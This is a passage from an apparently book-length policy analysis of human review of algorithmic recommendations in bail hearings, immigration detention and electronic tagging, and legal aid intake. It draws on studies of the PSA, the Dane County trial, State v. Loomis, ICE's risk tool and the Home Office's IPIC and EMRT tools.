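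APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* advises counties to leave detention out of the matrix, because it applies only after a judge has decided to release someone. Multnomah County's judges follow that approach and use the scores only to choose the level of monitoring. With cash bail, however, a man who cannot raise $500 stays in jail just as he would if a judge had ordered him detained. The guide's example tables leave out money conditions, partly because sound studies have not shown that such conditions improve court attendance or public safety.

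A person with no record who is accused of a serious violent crime will score very low, so many counties add instructions for such cases. In *Responsible Use of the PSA*, APPR advises against automatic increases, arguing that they undermine the research behind the tool and conflict with the principle that bail decisions should be individual. The *Pretrial Release Conditions Matrix* of Davis County, Utah, nevertheless provides for stricter supervision for certain categories of offence. In effect, officials there have overridden the score for everyone charged with those offences before a judge reads any file.

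### How well the scores sort people

Lovins and Magnuson (2026), in *Evidence to Move Forward*, compared PSA scores with outcomes for 7,077 people in Multnomah County. Of those with the lowest failure-to-appear score, 14.5% missed a court date, compared with 43.2% of those with the highest. New arrest rates ranged from 7.5% to 32.4%.

That difference between groups is real, but it leaves a lot of uncertainty about any one person. Given a random defendant who missed court and another who did not, the tool assigns the higher FTA score to the one who missed court about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For new arrests, the figure is 66%. For people charged with felonies, who have the most to lose, both figures drop to about 59%.

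The violence flag is much worse, at 52%. Of the 485 people flagged, 10.1% (about 49) were later arrested for a violent offence, against 5.8% (about 382) of the 6,592 others. The flag therefore missed almost nine in ten of those arrested for violence, and about nine in ten of the people it flagged were not later arrested for a violent offence.

Multnomah County had already decided to withhold the flag from its judges. This was useful human oversight, although nobody reviewed an individual case. The officials who studied the tool removed an output that would have misled judges, and a judge with five minutes and one file could not have discovered the problem.

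### The Dane County trial

Dane County tested the PSA in a randomized trial from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Half of first hearings came with the scores and the county's recommendation, which the court commissioner, the prosecutor and the defence lawyer could all see. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), by Imai, Greiner and colleagues, describes the trial as the first real-world field experiment of its kind.

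The scores changed decisions, though not by much. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports results for people with an NCA score of 5, like the man with the bicycle. Commissioners who saw the score gave these people a signature bond in 45% of cases, compared with 58% without it, and set cash bail of up to $500 in 30% of cases, compared with 19% without it.

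Over two years of follow-up, police arrested 28% of the defendants whose commissioners had the score and 27% of the others, a difference that was not significant. The two groups also did not differ significantly in missed court dates, violent arrests, days in jail or racial disparities.

Griffin and colleagues tentatively offer two explanations. One is that the PSA did not distinguish well between high-risk and low-risk people in Dane County. The other is that bail may have had little effect, since they estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave under a lenient decision but not under a stricter one. If that is right, even a perfect reviewer with a perfect score could have changed few outcomes by choosing between a signature bond and cash bail.

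Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used 1,891 interim cases to ask whether the score made the judge more accurate. This is difficult because nobody can see how a defendant who got cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Randomisation solves part of the problem. A judge can make two kinds of error:

errors = (signature bond, and he misbehaves) + (cash bail, though he would have behaved)

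Court records show the first number but not the second, which equals the number of people who would have behaved on a signature bond minus the number who got one and behaved. Because the hearings were split in half at random, the share of people who would have behaved on a signature bond is about the same in both halves, so comparing the halves cancels it out.

In an invented example, a judge holds 1,000 hearings without the score and 1,000 with it. Without it, he gives 750 signature bonds, of which 600 go well and 150 go badly. With it, he gives 720, of which 580 go well and 140 badly. The score has prevented ten bad releases but caused 20 needless demands for cash, so the judge has made ten more errors, although nobody can identify the 20 people affected.

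In the real data, the error rate did not change significantly. The judge went against the recommendation in 30.1% of cases when he had not seen it and in 24.5% when he had. The 5.6 percentage point gap is a fair measure of how much the tool influenced him. The 24.5% figure alone is not very informative, since most of the agreement would have happened anyway.

Following the tool's recommendations alone would have produced worse decisions than the judge's. The recommendations were harsher and would have required cash bail from more people who would have complied with a signature bond. This unnecessary use of cash bail was especially high among non-white defendants, although the PSA uses neither race nor gender. Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the same facts to Llama 3, a 2024 language model long since surpassed by newer ones, and its recommendations were also harsher than the judge's decisions.

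How the judge and the tool compare depends partly on how one weighs their errors. For missed court dates, the judge alone was clearly better than the tool alone only if a needless demand for cash counts at least 1.63 times as much as a release that goes wrong. For violent arrests, the threshold was 0.35. The tool alone did not outperform the judge alone at any weighting between 0.01 and 100.

The Dane County hearing passes two tests of meaningful review, because the judge had authority over the decision and did not default to the tool's output. But the judge did no better with the tool than without it. A definition of meaningful review based only on the reviewer would count this as a success.

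### Judges who override

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It examined 37,855 cases before 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city used its own tool, not the PSA, and that tool did recommend detention for people with the highest score for new arrests.

The judges overrode the risk score's recommendation in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the people recommended for release and released 54% of those recommended for detention.

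To judge these overrides, the economists needed to know how many people would have misbehaved if the algorithm had chosen whom to release. They relied on the court's shift system, which assigns cases to judges more or less by chance. Some judges release nearly everyone below a given score, so the misconduct rate among the people they release is close to the rate for the whole group. The economists estimated the whole group's rate by extending this pattern to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone in it. They then compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants, so that judges were marked down only for choosing the wrong people, not for being lenient.

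By that measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. On average, their discretion raised misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

The 10% of judges who beat the algorithm overrode it about as often as the weaker judges did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They seem to have made better use of information the tool did not have. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and money, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk people after hearing about a different defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. The better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

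So an inspector could not tell the two groups apart by counting overrides. Training in how the tool works would not obviously help either, because all the judges in this city had received it.

The two studies' findings conflict less than they seem to. In Dane County, the tool did worse than the judge mainly because its recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions. Angelova and colleagues removed that difference by comparing judge and algorithm at the same release rate, so their comparison measures only how well each told higher-risk defendants from lower-risk ones. The tools and hearings also differed. Dane County's commissioners sat with a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, while judges in the other study usually decided from a written report before the hearing began. The lawyers may have supplied information that made the difference, but neither study tested this.

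Judges' independence also looks weaker in practice than in law. According to *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), judges facing re-election became much more likely just before the vote to follow a recommendation to detain, and went back to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct rates hardly changed. No manager had told the judges to follow the tool, but rejecting a recommendation could have become a campaign issue.

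### Kentucky, where the effect wore off

In 2011, Kentucky passed a law to give risk scores more influence over bail decisions. It required judges to consider a risk assessment and made release without money bail the default for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, unless the judge gave a reason to decide otherwise.

In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), the economist Megan Stevenson found that judges immediately changed how they set bail, but releases rose only slightly. The change eroded as judges returned to their old habits, and within a few years the release rate was lower than before the reform. Missed court dates and new arrests rose slightly. The reform would have looked successful in a study that stopped after six months, so anyone who tests a reviewer's behaviour should probably test it again two years later.

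In an early paper on Kentucky, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), the economist Alex Albright found that judges were more likely to override the lenient default for moderate-risk Black defendants than for white defendants with similar risk. Each override might have come with a plausible reason. As with the résumé experiment in the previous section, the inequality shows only across many cases, so a rule that tests one review at a time would miss it.

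Later work by Albright helps to explain why judges follow recommendations. Kentucky gave judges recommendations in some cases and not in others, and a lenient recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that this happened even where the predicted risk was the same. The judges had learned nothing new about the defendant. Albright's explanation is that a mistake does less harm to a judge who can point to a recommendation if a released defendant commits a crime. Fear of blame usually pushes reviewers towards detention, but here the tool seems to have protected some of them from blame for leniency.

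Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on courts and also concluded that such tools have so far had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing decisions.

### A court's own rule: State v. Loomis

The best-known judicial statement about reviewing a risk score comes from *State v. Loomis* (2016), a sentencing case in Wisconsin, where the Dane County trial took place. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a car that police linked to a drive-by shooting. The court's report on him included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool whose maker kept the weights secret, and he received six years in prison. He argued that he could not challenge a score without seeing how it was calculated.

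Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld the sentence but limited what judges may do with such scores. They may not use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and a score may not be the determining factor in whether he can safely stay in the community. The sentencing judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Every report with a COMPAS score must warn the judge that:

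- the maker's secrecy prevents anyone from seeing how the tool weighs the factors;
- the tool compares the defendant with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin;
- some studies have raised the question whether it rates minority offenders as higher risks than it should;
- such tools need constant monitoring and updating as populations change;
- its developers did not design it for sentencing.

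The requirement of independent reasons is, in effect, a rule about human review. It resembles the European guidelines' expectation that a reviewer takes other factors into account, and it leaves a record that a higher court can read. But it is easy to satisfy. The judge who sentenced Loomis later explained that he had used the score only to corroborate his own view and would have imposed the same sentence without it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this explanation, whereas the Amsterdam Court of Appeal required evidence when Uber gave a similar assurance.

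*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) reports that judges in Virginia gave longer sentences to defendants with higher risk scores and shorter sentences to those with lower scores. Another version of the abstract adds that judges followed recommendations of leniency more often for white defendants.

Warnings are the weakest part of *Loomis*. In Vicente and Matute's experiments, a general warning was not enough, but stating the tool's error rate helped. A Wisconsin-style warning for bail could state that nine out of ten people flagged for violence were not arrested for it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the outcome, would also have required the judge to put on record "a meaningful process" for weighing the tool's strengths and weaknesses.

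*Loomis* does not bind a court commissioner at a bail hearing, but a defence lawyer could cite it by analogy. Its first warning would not apply to the PSA, because the PSA's weights are public.

### Which rules reach a bail hearing

Hardly any of the definitions in the earlier sections apply to a judge who consults a risk score.

| Rule | Does it reach the bail judge? |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | No, because a separate EU directive covers criminal justice |
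| Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 | Only if the decision is solely automated |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Probably for a machine-learning tool made for courts, doubtful for a points table |
| California's rules | No, they cover businesses |
| Colorado's Act | No, it covers neither detention nor state courts |
| *State v. Loomis* | Only by analogy |
| New Jersey's bail statute | Yes, it requires reasons for some departures from a recommendation |
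| Idaho's 2019 law | Yes, it gives defendants access to the tool's workings |

A European judge who sees a risk score when deciding on detention is rarely making a solely automated decision. A defendant might argue, as in the SCHUFA case, that the score was itself the decision, but he would need to show that judges almost always follow it. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city rejected more than half of the recommendations to detain.

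A second obstacle in Europe, often called the judicial exemption, is that data protection authorities may not supervise courts acting in their judicial capacity. The UK has the same rule. The reason is sound, since a regulator that could order a judge to reconsider a bail decision would threaten her independence. The rule on automated decisions still applies to courts, but a defendant would have to raise a sham review on appeal. He would have to argue to another judge that the first had not really thought about his case, probably without access to information about how she had used the tool.

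The AI Act's high-risk list covers tools that assist courts "in researching and interpreting facts and the law" and tools that law enforcement authorities use to assess the risk of offending. A machine-learning tool for bail would probably fall into one of these categories once the duties begin in December 2027. The PSA might not, because the Act's definition of AI requires a system to infer how to produce its outputs, and a county could argue that software which adds up nine fixed answers doesn't do that. A scoring table with public weights may well deserve lighter rules than a secret model, but the Dane County results show that a simple tool can still recommend cash bail for too many people.

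Of the two American statutes that mention bail tools, Idaho's requires the records behind a tool to be open to the public, lets a defendant inspect the calculation of his own score, and bars makers from invoking trade secrets. These rules would have solved most of Loomis's problem. New Jersey's statute requires a judge to explain any release conditions that depart from the tool's recommendation. Because a judge who follows the recommendation need not explain why, the statute makes agreeing slightly easier than disagreeing.

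### Colorado's conditions in a five-minute hearing

Suppose a legislature applied the strictest definitions of meaningful human review to bail anyway. Colorado's Act and its August draft rules are the most detailed, and the bail hearing in the mid-Atlantic city is a good test because Angelova and colleagues describe it closely. The defendant appears by video from the jail. The judge has usually already decided from a report with the scores, the charges and some notes, and typically asks the defendant nothing. The prosecutor is almost never there, the public defender offers only perfunctory information, and the hearing generally takes less than five minutes.

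The judge has enough *authority* for meaningful review. Whatever the tool recommends, the judge can release the defendant, detain them or set conditions. No loan officer or platform employee has comparable power.

The bail hearing fails on *primary evidence*. The judge can see from the report that the man with the bicycle missed a hearing, but the hospital letter that explains why may be at his home. Colorado's standard requires only available evidence, and little is available the morning after an arrest, so a judge could comply fully and never learn why he missed the hearing.

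Whether the judge spends enough *time* on the decision depends on the standard. If the standard is how long the same decision would take by hand, as the Dutch regulator suggests, the judge meets it, because a bail hearing without a score can be just as short. That standard is flawed because it works only if the manual process was careful.

*Independence* depends on whether the tool or the judge made the first decision. The judge is independent of the tool if the tool made it, but if the judge did, the August draft's ban on reviewing one's own decision means that the defendant needs a second judge. The law in many places provides one through a motion or appeal, though the defendant may wait days to see that judge.

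The easiest improvement would be to require judges to give their reasons in writing. United States federal law already requires written findings and a written statement of reasons when a judge orders detention before trial. If county judges wrote a sentence or two about what besides the score supported their decision, the judge reviewing it would have something to examine. However, a judge could meet this requirement by using a standard phrase for every defendant, without thinking about the individual case.

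A *stay*, which keeps a tenant in his home during the review, does not carry over to bail decisions. For a man in jail, a stay means release, and whether to release him is what the judge has to decide. A legislature could adopt the stay for people the tool rates as low risk. For everyone else, it would amount to abolishing detention for as long as the review lasts.

The draft's 45-day deadline for completing a review is its worst fit for bail. According to Multnomah County's report, the first court appearance comes 24 to 36 hours after a jail booking, so the deadline is at least 30 times as long. After 45 days, the man may have lost his job, or pleaded guilty because that was the quickest way home. Federal law is closer to what bail requires, since it generally limits a delay of the detention hearing to three days at the prosecutor's request and five at the defendant's.

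A rule written for bail would therefore look different from one written for credit or housing. It would need a second hearing within a day or two, before another judge, with a lawyer who has had an hour to call the hospital and the employer. That would cost much more than a warning on a report. The evidence from the better judges suggests the money would be well spent, because their advantage came from facts about the person that the tool did not have.

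### Summaries of the bail file

Newer software produces text instead of scores. A language model can condense a criminal record, a police report and a jail interview into half a page, or draft an argument for or against release. Police departments already use programs such as Axon's Draft One, which writes first drafts of reports from body-camera audio. Public defenders use software to transcribe and search recordings.

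Prosecutors have also started using AI. In November 2025 the district attorney of Nevada County, California, admitted that a prosecutor had used it for a filing that contained a false citation. The office withdrew the filing. Lawyers for a man held without bail in the same county said they had found similar errors in the brief opposing his release, but the office did not accept that AI had caused them.

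Rules written for scores mostly do not cover summaries. Colorado, for example, excludes summarising tools. The AI Act has an exception for systems that only prepare an assessment a person will make, unless they profile people. A European court that wanted to avoid the Act's duties would argue that a summary of a bail file only condenses it. The defendant could answer that a text describing how reliable he is evaluates him. The warnings in *Loomis* apply to COMPAS scores, and a summary may contain no score.

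The reasoning behind these exclusions is that a summary leaves the decision to the reader. Formally it does, but a summary is harder to check than a score. A lawyer can verify each of the PSA's nine answers in a minute, and Lovins and Magnuson could test its predictions against thousands of outcomes. Suppose a model summarises the file of the man with the bicycle and writes, accurately, that he "failed to appear last year while another case was pending". If the file contained the hospital letter and the summary left it out, the judge would see nothing on the page to disagree with, and her decision would not be recorded as an agreement with the tool or as an override.

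The usual tests of a reviewer also fail when judges receive a summary, because it contains no recommendation to compare with their decisions. Dane County could measure the influence of the score by hiding the recommendation in half the hearings and counting how often the judge's decision matched it. A court using summaries could still give judges the full file in half of hearings and the summary in the other half, then compare release rates. It could also remove a helpful fact from some summaries in a training exercise and see whether anybody opens the file to look for it.

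Courts have so far relied on telling judges to check AI output. California's Rule 10.430, adopted in July 2025, required every court that allows generative AI to have a policy by mid-December, including a duty to take reasonable steps to verify what the software produces. The rule covers court staff, but it covers judges only in tasks outside their role of deciding cases. For bail decisions, a separate standard recommends similar precautions to judges without requiring them. Interim guidance for the federal courts, also from July 2025, cautions judges against delegating core judicial functions to AI. In October 2025, New York's court system limited judges and staff to approved AI tools, and the judiciary of England and Wales updated its guidance, which says AI may be useful for summarising if the judge makes sure the summary is accurate.

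A duty to verify is a weaker definition of review than it sounds, because a judge can find out what a summary left out only by reading the file, and once she has read the file she does not need the summary. With a 40-page record and five minutes, she would have to read eight pages a minute. She will probably check the statements in the summary and assume it left out nothing important. Giving the same summary to the defence lawyer before the hearing would help more, since he knows what his client told him and would notice that it didn't mention the hospital.

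Police reports can raise the same problem before a case reaches the judge. If a rule requires her to read the primary evidence, she may be reading a narrative that software drafted and an officer signed. A California law in force since January 2026 requires police to disclose on the report that they used AI and to keep the first draft. This lets a defence lawyer compare the draft with the signed version and the recording, but not in the hours between an arrest and a five-minute hearing.

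## Immigration detention and electronic tagging: officials reviewing a recommendation

In the United States and the United Kingdom, immigration officials have approved computer recommendations to detain people or keep them on electronic tags. Both governments maintain that a person made each decision. Immigration officials can't count on being able to reject a recommendation without asking a manager, as judges can with risk scores, because the department that employs them usually also decides how the software works.

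### The American risk tool

Federal law requires US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) to detain some of the people it arrests. ICE can hold the others until an immigration court hears their case, or release them, sometimes on a bond that they lose if they fail to appear. The choice is supposed to depend on whether the person is likely to abscond and whether they are a danger to the public.

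Since 2012 or 2013 (accounts differ), officers have made this choice with a program called the Risk Classification Assessment. An officer enters facts about the person, including family and community ties, according to the Bronx Times article *Bronx Defenders secure settlement with ICE to end its secret practice*. The program rates flight risk and danger and recommends an outcome. The study *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention* lists three possible outcomes: detention, release on bond, or release under supervision in the community. A supervisor makes the final decision and may override the recommendation.

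In theory this was a liberal reform, as the tool was meant to discourage officers from detaining people who posed little risk. But ICE kept the method secret for years, until Evans and Koulish (2020) published it in *Manipulating Risk*. They concluded that the algorithm tied detention to enforcement policy instead of risk. At that time the US was detaining more than 350,000 migrants a year through ICE.

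### Removing the recommendation to release

In June 2017 ICE changed the program so that it could no longer recommend release. The new version also rated significantly more people as risks, according to a court filing by the New York Civil Liberties Union, NYCLU (2020). The supervisor could still release people, but she now had to do so without a recommendation from the program, and more often for people it had labelled a risk.

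In New York, ICE released about 30% to 40% of eligible people on bond or on their promise to return in 2013 and 2014, but only about 1% to 2% in 2018 and 2019. These figures come from an analysis of ICE's own data, reported in Midpage's *Velesaca v. Wolf* (2020), a summary of the court case that followed.

The software change probably doesn't explain the whole fall. The people who sued alleged that in mid-2017, when the program changed, ICE's New York office adopted an unwritten policy of releasing almost nobody. Supervisors who knew of such a policy would have detained people whatever the software recommended. The two changes came too close together for anyone to separate their effects with these figures.

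There is still good reason to think the default mattered. A lenient recommendation seems to have protected Kentucky's judges from blame if something went wrong. ICE removed that protection, so a supervisor who released someone after June 2017 had no such recommendation to cite if that person disappeared.

### Velesaca v. Decker

NYCLU and the Bronx Defenders, a public defence office, brought a class action in 2020 for people whom ICE's New York office had detained or would detain without bond. ICE denied having a no-release policy. The judge granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while the case continues. The injunction required the office to drop the policy, assess each person individually and decide on release within 48 hours of arrest, according to ACLU's *NYCLU and Bronx Defenders Statement on Preliminary Injunction in No-Release Lawsuit* (2020).

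Federal law already required an individual assessment, so the case didn't depend on whether software had made the decisions. The release figures supported the claim that ICE had stopped making these assessments. A sudden collapse in releases at one office while the statute stayed the same is much better evidence of that than an override rate would be, though a change in who was arrested could explain part of the drop.

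The order seems to have changed little at first. In December 2020 NYCLU asked the judge to enforce it, because ICE's chosen witness had testified that the agency had not identified any substantive policy or practice to change. ICE had created a new form and taken other limited steps, but it was still using the 2017 version of the program. ACLU's *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy* reports that the plaintiffs wanted the version before it restored. ICE's response is at least consistent with its denial that it had a no-release policy, since an agency that believes it has no such policy will find nothing to withdraw.

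The parties later settled. According to the Bronx Times, the settlement secures a fair release assessment for everyone ICE arrests, although the lawsuit concerned only the New York office. The law review article *Punishing with impunity* describes the program as still guiding decisions under the Biden administration, while the number of people in detention rose. It is unclear whether ICE still uses the program in 2026 and, if so, which version.

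### Two Home Office tools

The UK's Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which applies preset "business rules" to people whom the Home Office could detain or remove. It recommends whose case to take up next and what action to consider, such as detention, removal, an offer of voluntary departure, or referral to another department that may cut off services. A second tool, the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool (EMRT), is used for people on immigration bail who wear a GPS ankle tag.

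Most of what outsiders know about these tools comes from the campaign group Privacy International, which spent a year making freedom-of-information requests, and from lawyers whose clients the tools affected. The Home Office withheld many details because it feared migrants would use them to "game" the system. Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* summarises the results.

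Caseworkers must write a justification to reject an IPIC recommendation, but not to accept one. They also have more time to reverse a rejection than an acceptance. Both rules make it easier to agree with the tool.

The EMRT is for the three-monthly reviews in which the Home Office must decide whether tagging is still appropriate. It typically recommends either keeping the ankle tag or moving the person to a portable tracker, and the reviewer can only accept or reject the recommendation. The tool can also produce a "harm score", which sets the minimum time on the ankle tag. Privacy International found an unpublished policy that seems to treat any period when a tag is out of contact as a breach of bail. A flat battery could therefore count against the wearer at his next review, and he might never find out.

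### Why accepting is cheaper

The rule about justifications can leave a caseworker too little time to reject every wrong recommendation. In a hypothetical example, she gets 30 recommendations in a day of seven and a half hours. Reading a file properly takes her 12 minutes, and justifying a rejection takes another ten. Reading all 30 files takes six hours, which leaves time for nine rejections. If 12 of the recommendations are wrong, she has to accept three that she knows are wrong, skim some files, or finish late. A colleague who accepts every recommendation unread, at a minute each, finishes in half an hour.

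The extra work of making a correction also put off the people in the labelling experiment, who had no manager waiting for their results.

The Home Office could defend requiring officials to explain rejections but not acceptances. Written reasons show which business rules produce bad recommendations, and they discourage officials from letting people off, or singling them out, on a whim. Those are sensible aims, but an official can accept a recommendation on a whim too. Requiring one supporting fact from the file for each acceptance would take a minute or so and leave a record to audit. Some caseworkers would paste in the same sentence every time, but an auditor could see that.

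When disagreeing with the tool takes more effort than agreeing, the result isn't always bad for the person concerned, because the extra effort strengthens whatever the tool recommends. If the EMRT recommends removing someone's ankle tag, a reviewer's reluctance to disagree helps that person. The default matters more, and the managers who set it do not have to look at any individual's file. ICE could change the outcome of thousands of cases by altering the recommendations, without taking any power away from supervisors.

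Workload pressure can do similar damage. Neither set of documents reveals a numerical target like those in Australia's Robodebt scheme, although the alleged no-release policy in New York would have worked like a target of zero releases. *Constantly on edge* (2023), a report on GPS tagging, counted 622 overdue quarterly reviews in July 2023. A manager with that backlog has good reason to welcome a tool that reduces a review to "accept" or "reject".

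IPIC also affects which files officials review, because they can filter cases by nationality, location and other criteria. If they pull up only one nationality, enforcement will fall on that group even if caseworkers review every file fairly. Reviewing individual files cannot correct this, since the caseworker never sees the people the filter left out.

### The Home Office's account and the regulator's response

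The Home Office says that the tools make recommendations and its officials make decisions. Its 2021 data protection impact assessment for IPIC mentions "ongoing reviews and testing" to prevent wrong recommendations. Privacy International asked whether these checks cover every recommendation or only a sample.

The ICO also handles disputes about freedom of information. In its November 2024 decision on Privacy International's request, it accepted that IPIC does not make automated decisions. This gives the Home Office only limited support, because a dispute about which documents the ministry had to release is poorly suited to establishing what caseworkers do with a recommendation.

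Privacy International filed a formal complaint about both tools with the regulator in August 2025. Its main argument about human review is that the process encourages officials to accept recommendations with little scrutiny, so some decisions may in effect be solely automated. It asked the regulator to stop the Home Office from using the tools, or at least make it comply with the law. Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* still reported no outcome in May 2026.

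A weakness of the complaint is that it relies on manuals, disclosures and evidence from lawyers, and does not show how often caseworkers reject recommendations or how long they spend on a file. Its wording is careful ("appear", "seemingly"). The Home Office could supply those figures, and could also have a sample of cases decided again blind.

The regulator has acted against the Home Office on related matters. The ICO (2024) issued an enforcement notice and a warning over a pilot that tagged up to 600 people who had arrived by unauthorised routes, because the ministry had not properly assessed the privacy risks. Privacy International's *Analysis of the Disclosures following the ICO Enforcement Notice on GPS Tagging* suggests that little has changed since. In November 2026 the ICO reprimanded the ministry over a separate border watchlist system, from which staff had removed around 5,000 incorrect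 records by March (ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border*). Caseworkers who accept recommendations without reading them are relying on records kept by the same ministry.

### Judges ask for evidence of a decision

British courts have ruled on the tagging of migrants but, as far as the published summaries show, not on either tool. In the most useful ruling, *ADL* (May 2024), four people challenged the tags they wore on immigration bail. Three had criminal convictions, and the fourth was an asylum seeker who had survived torture and trafficking.

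BID, a charity that supports immigration detainees, reports in *High Court finds widespread unlawfulness in Government's electronic tagging regime* that the High Court found the Home Office had not reasonably engaged with the circumstances of the people it tagged, answered their representations or justified the GPS tags. The Home Office had therefore failed in its duty to make a conscious decision, and had also failed to carry out the quarterly reviews.

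The burden of proof mattered here, as it did when Uber lost its appeal in Amsterdam. Landmark Chambers' *Public law update back to school webinar*, a presentation by barristers, notes that the Home Office had to show that it had considered the matters listed in the Immigration Act 2016, and could not. The Home Office has the same problem when an IPIC caseworker accepts a recommendation without writing anything, because it can show a judge that she clicked but may have no record of what she considered.

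### Which requirement catches the fault

All these officials could look at more than a score, and most had formal power to change the outcome. The threshold test in data protection law does not apply to ICE, but its criteria help identify what went wrong in each case.

| | ICE supervisor | IPIC caseworker | EMRT reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to change the outcome | Yes | Yes | Can reject a recommendation, but apparently not change the harm score |
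| Information beyond the output | The person's file | The file, but nothing from a person who doesn't know about the tool | Compliance records, possibly without the wearer's explanation |
| Freedom from pressure to agree | No, if the alleged policy existed | Reduced by the rule on justifications | Reduced by the narrow choice |

The ICE supervisor does not meet the requirement of independence. The Spanish regulator lists independence among its criteria, and Colorado's August draft barred upper management from steering a reviewer, though only in companies. The European guidelines' phrase "actual influence on the result" might also cover this case, since a supervisor who may not release anyone has no influence on the result.

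Yet the threshold test is whether a machine has replaced a person, and in New York managers may have done so instead. If they decided to detain nearly everyone and had the program changed to match, then people made the decision, without considering the individual. ICE could fairly say that this was not automation. The supervisors' problem would not have been automation bias either, because they would have been following their employer.

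The IPIC caseworker has the authority and probably enough information to reject a wrong recommendation, but she has no reason to do so. The most direct remedy would be a duty to record reasons for accepting recommendations as well as for rejecting them. The Home Office could also argue that IPIC falls outside the UK's statutory test altogether, because the ICO's draft guidance does not treat applying a fixed rule as a decision, though that would be an odd result for a tool that helps choose whom to detain.

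The EMRT's harm score is the easiest case to bring under the rules on automated decisions. If the score fixes the minimum time someone must wear an ankle tag and no official can change that minimum, nobody is meaningfully involved in that part of the decision. Scoring how much harm someone may do is profiling, even if the score only applies rules, as the Home Office might again reply.

Even a finding that these decisions are solely automated might not help the tagged person much, because the right to human intervention would probably lead to another Home Office official looking at the same screen and facing the same backlog. Judges in New York and London enforced a duty to consider the individual and be able to prove it, which applies whether the pressure on officials comes from software or from a manager. But people had to go to court to enforce it. One of the four claimants in *ADL* had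 worn a tag for almost two years. Doughty Street Chambers' *Upper Tribunal gives judgment in first challenge to Home Office policy* reports that Mark Nelson, who brought that challenge, had worn his for 18 months by the time of the hearing without ever being found in breach of bail.

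## Sorting applicants for legal aid

Almost anyone who wants to fight an eviction or a benefit cut in court needs a lawyer, as did the migrants who challenged their ankle tags. People who cannot pay for one can apply to a legal aid office, which gives free help in civil cases. In the United States, these offices turn away about as many eligible people as they help, and some have begun to use AI to help sort applicants.

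A legal aid office gains nothing by refusing somebody it could help. It has too few staff, so reviewing refusals takes time away from clients.

### How an office chooses its clients

The Legal Services Corporation (LSC), an independent nonprofit that Congress set up in 1974, is the largest funder of civil legal aid in the United States. It funds 129 local organisations, which must follow its rules on whom they may help. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) caps applicants' household income at 125% of the federal poverty guidelines and requires each organisation to limit applicants' assets. The income cap for 2026 is $19,950 for a single person and $41,250 for a family of four (Legal Services Corporation, *LSC says $2 billion needed*, 2026).

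Even the income limit leaves room for judgement. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) allows an office to accept someone above its limit who is trying to keep a benefit meant for people on low incomes. A notice from the Legal Services Corporation (2026) lists incomes up to 200% of the federal poverty guidelines to help offices assess such applicants.

The type of case matters as much as income. Each office's governing body must adopt a written statement of priorities that determines which cases the office may take, according to FindLaw's copy of the rules. The governing body considers factors such as how important a problem is to clients, whether the law can solve it and whether other help exists, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2013). The office also needs a policy for emergencies that fall outside its priorities.

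Staff then check for conflicts of interest, since an office that already represents a landlord cannot normally act for his tenant. Many offices also consider the merits of the case. One programme in St Louis takes disrepair cases only if the tenant has told the landlord about the problem and the landlord has failed to act.

The Stanford Legal Design Lab's *Legal Aid Intake & Screening AI* (2025) describes how the Legal Aid Society of San Bernardino in California screens applicants. An intake worker follows a script that can run to more than seven pages and applies over 30 rules, which may change with the funding. An interview can take 20 to 30 minutes, and callers may wait an hour or more for one. Human screeners make mistakes too, and a new employee might turn away someone who fits an exception.

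The Legal Services Corporation (LSC) counted every request its offices received during four weeks in October 2021. According to its *Reports from the Field*, 49% of the eligible problems that people brought got no help. Just over half of those fell outside the office's priorities, and another 18% were within them but the office had no money. In most of the remaining 30%, the office lost contact with the applicant. The *LSC Budget Request FY 2027* puts the number of eligible people turned away at 1.8 million a year, also 49%. Of the people who get help, 29% have a lawyer represent them fully.

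A tool that judged eligibility perfectly would therefore still leave half of the eligible applicants without help.

In England and Wales, the government pays private lawyers and advice charities to provide legal aid through the Legal Aid Agency, part of the Ministry of Justice. The Legal Aid, Sentencing and Punishment of Offenders Act 2012 sets out which kinds of case the agency may fund, and applicants generally have to pass a means test and a merits test. The lawyer or charity usually applies the tests for early advice, while the agency usually decides applications for representation in court. The agency's counts of refusals cannot include people who never found a lawyer with time to apply on their behalf.

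### The tools on trial

Software was rejecting legal aid applicants before language models arrived. ATJ Library's *VA Legal Aid Society's New Online Triage System Dramatically Realigns Staff Resources* describes a Virginia tool that asked fixed questions about location, income and type of case. In eight months it diverted 1,800 ineligible people to other resources. Fixed rules work well for checking a postcode, but they cannot determine whether a tenant's broken heating is "severe".

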